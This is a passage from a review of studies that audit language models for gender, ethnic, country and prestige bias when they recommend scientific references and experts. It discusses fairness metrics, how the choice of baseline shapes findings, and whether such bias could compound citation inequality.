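*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) applied the same logic to gender. The experiment used 660 papers from 22 fields, each with 50 real references, and gave every candidate reference invented authors, all male or all female. When five of the 20 references in a pool had women's names, for example, the model received four versions of the list. Each reference had women's names in one version and men's in the other three, so men's and women's names appeared on exactly the same papers. The model then picked the ten most relevant references.

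The results imply the following differences between how often the models chose a reference under men's names and under women's:

| Make-up of the pool | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | Men 6% more often | Men 2% more often | Men 3% more often | Men 4% more often |
| Mostly women | Men 4% more often | Men 2% more often | Women 6% more often | Women 4% more often |

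GPT-4o favoured men whether the pool was mostly men or mostly women, while the two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority. Most of GPT-4o-mini's differences were not statistically significant. When the pool was evenly split, no model showed a significant gap, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for men. An instruction to ignore gender helped only slightly, but removing the names would eliminate the problem.

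These gaps are small. If women wrote 30 per cent of the references in a pool, a 6 per cent advantage for men would reduce women's share of the selected papers to about 28.8 per cent. The gap in GPT-4o's choices grew as the pool became larger and the selection stricter, as one would expect with a glass ceiling. But asking the model for more references from a pool of fixed size did not significantly shrink the gap.

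An experiment on peer review found a similar pattern for prominence and gender. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, asked GPT-4o-mini to assess ten published papers many times under different invented authors. The model scored the papers' quality about 1 per cent lower as editor and 0.6 per cent lower as reviewer when the affiliation was a little-known state university instead of Harvard or Stanford. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3 per cent or less. No human reviewers assessed the same manuscripts, so the experiment cannot show whether the model favours prestigious universities more than people do.

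### Naming experts

Asking a language model to name leading physicists is closer to using a people recommender. Barolo and colleagues made such requests to six open-weight models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families three times a day for a month, starting in December 2024. They compared the people named with all authors who had published in American Physical Society journals.

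All six models strongly favoured senior, productive and highly cited researchers. Gemma 2 included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations. When asked for scientists similar to a randomly chosen, little-known woman, however, the models named people near the middle of the population in publications and citations. The preference for prominent researchers therefore depends partly on the question, and a request for the "most influential" experts invites famous names.

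Women's average share of the recommended names was close to their share of all authors. The gaps by ethnicity and country were clearer. The models under-represented people with Asian names, the largest ethnic group in the data. Scientists based in the United States were 30 per cent of all authors but made up more than half of the recommendations.

Four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five. This could happen without a glass ceiling. If women were 15 per cent of the candidates, five names drawn at random would all be men 44 per cent of the time. Asking the same model again adds little evidence, because it often repeats its answer. Comparing women's share across lists of 5, 20, 100 and 500 names would be a better test.

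*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), a second audit from the same series, tested 22 newer models between December 2025 and January 2026, including versions of Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek, Llama 4, Qwen3 and Grok 4. It distinguishes diversity from parity, which people often confuse. Diversity is highest when every group has an equal share of the list, while parity is highest when each group's share of the list matches its share of the population. Parity falls by half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares.

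If women are 15 per cent of physicists, a list with 15 per cent women has a perfect parity score of 1 but a diversity score of only 0.61. A list with equal numbers of men and women has a diversity score of 1 and a parity score of 0.65. The parity score alone doesn't show which group is underrepresented, because lists with 5 and 25 per cent women both score 0.9.

The same measure works for prominence. The audit divides physicists by prominence into the bottom half, the next 30 per cent, the next 15 per cent and an elite 5 per cent. A list of only elite physicists would have a parity of 0.05, whatever its mix of men and women.

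Espín-Noboa and Méndez then varied what a user can control. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, produced different names but hardly changed the mix of groups. By contrast, the random promotion that Pandey and colleagues tested in search gave unvisited pages a real chance of being seen. Adding web search to the Gemini models lowered gender and ethnic diversity. Asking for a balanced list raised diversity, but more of the names did not belong to real physicists. When the researchers asked only for women, the lists came closer to the population in prominence, perhaps because the models had fewer famous women to name.

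The third audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 models and uses Semantic Scholar as its reference. The researchers varied the language, location and role in the prompt, as well as the field and seniority requested. They report that parity depended mainly on this context rather than on the choice of model. Prompts set in Japan produced accurate lists dominated by highly productive scholars, while prompts set in South Africa produced less accurate lists.

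Language models' bias toward famous researchers may arise partly because the models have learned more about them. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested how well DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral could list researchers' co-authors. The models did better for highly cited researchers, though the difference was smaller in clinical medicine and in parts of Africa.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

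*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the other audits. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, and found no significant gap by gender, race or country. Their abstract reports a tendency to recommend highly cited papers, but they reject that hypothesis in their own test.

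The models' papers had fewer citations on average than the baseline, but so would almost any list, because the baseline consisted of leading papers and scholars that the researchers chose using citation rankings and their own judgement. Tian and colleagues also discarded recommended papers with fewer than 100 citations, which removed the papers that could have shown a model recommending lesser-known work. Both statements in the study can be true, since the recommended papers were better known than ordinary papers but less known than the most famous ones.

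The same problem affects the result on gender. In a field of 10,000 scholars, women might be 20 per cent of everyone but 10 per cent of the 100 most cited. A model that ignores gender and names 50 of those 100 at random would name five women on average. Women would then be 10 per cent of the names, which is half their share of the field but equal to their share of the 100 most cited. The comparison with the field measures what users see, while the comparison with the most cited measures whether the model adds to the gender gap already in the citation ranking.

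If women were also 20 per cent of the 100 most cited, the same model would have no gender gap on either baseline, although it would still ignore 99 per cent of the field. A strong tilt to the prominent and a group gap can therefore occur separately. The audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Models | Baseline | Tilt to the already prominent | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | GPT-4o | Human authors' references | Strong | Not measured |
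| Barolo and colleagues | Llama 3 and 3.1, Gemma 2, Mixtral | All authors in the society's journals | Strong | Little by gender on average, clearer by ethnicity |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GLM-4 | Selected leading papers and scholars | None beyond the baseline | None significant |
| He | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku | Same papers under different names | Not measured | Small, and reversed in some pools |
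| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Same papers under different names and universities | Small, by university | Very small on average |

The most useful baseline for judging the effect of adopting these tools would be what the same researchers would have found without them. A model that names 10 per cent women would improve on a search page with 8 per cent but do worse than one with 12. Human reference lists come closest to this baseline, because the researchers who compiled them probably used search engines.

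Newer models may also behave differently. The most recent models tested in these studies are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, in the experiment that hid signs of status. Most evidence on gender comes from GPT-4o and models of similar age, so it may not describe the leading models of late 2026 well.

### From a skewed answer to cumulative advantage

A model that names famous papers is biased towards them, but this bias creates a rich-get-richer effect only if researchers act on the suggestions, the suggested papers gain citations they would not otherwise have received, and those extra citations make later recommendations more likely. None of these audits examines all of these steps.

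Alemohammad and colleagues tested part of it by adding the papers that eight of the models wrote to the pool and repeating the exercise. By the last round, the original 120 papers were about 8 per cent of the pool but still received 15.6 per cent of the citations. The models' preferences persisted as the pool grew. However, the researchers still chose at random which papers to show, so being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear in the next round.

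Whether a tilt towards the top papers compounds depends on human authors as well as on models. Suppose human authors direct 30 per cent of their references to the top 1 per cent of papers and models direct 60 per cent there, as in the GPT-4o experiment. If models choose a tenth of all references, the top papers' share rises to 33 per cent. If each new generation of models then doubles the share it finds in the literature, but human authors stay at 30 per cent, the share levels off just below 34 per cent. If human authors instead match the share they find in the literature, it grows by a tenth with every generation until something limits it.

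A literature-search tool could test the first steps directly by randomly choosing which of two papers with almost equal scores to recommend. Researchers could then compare the citations of the recommended papers with those of the papers not chosen. If papers gain five citations a year on average, with a standard deviation of ten, the study would need about 6,300 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase. To test the last step, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on the literature with the extra citations and one on the literature without them, and compare which papers they recommend.
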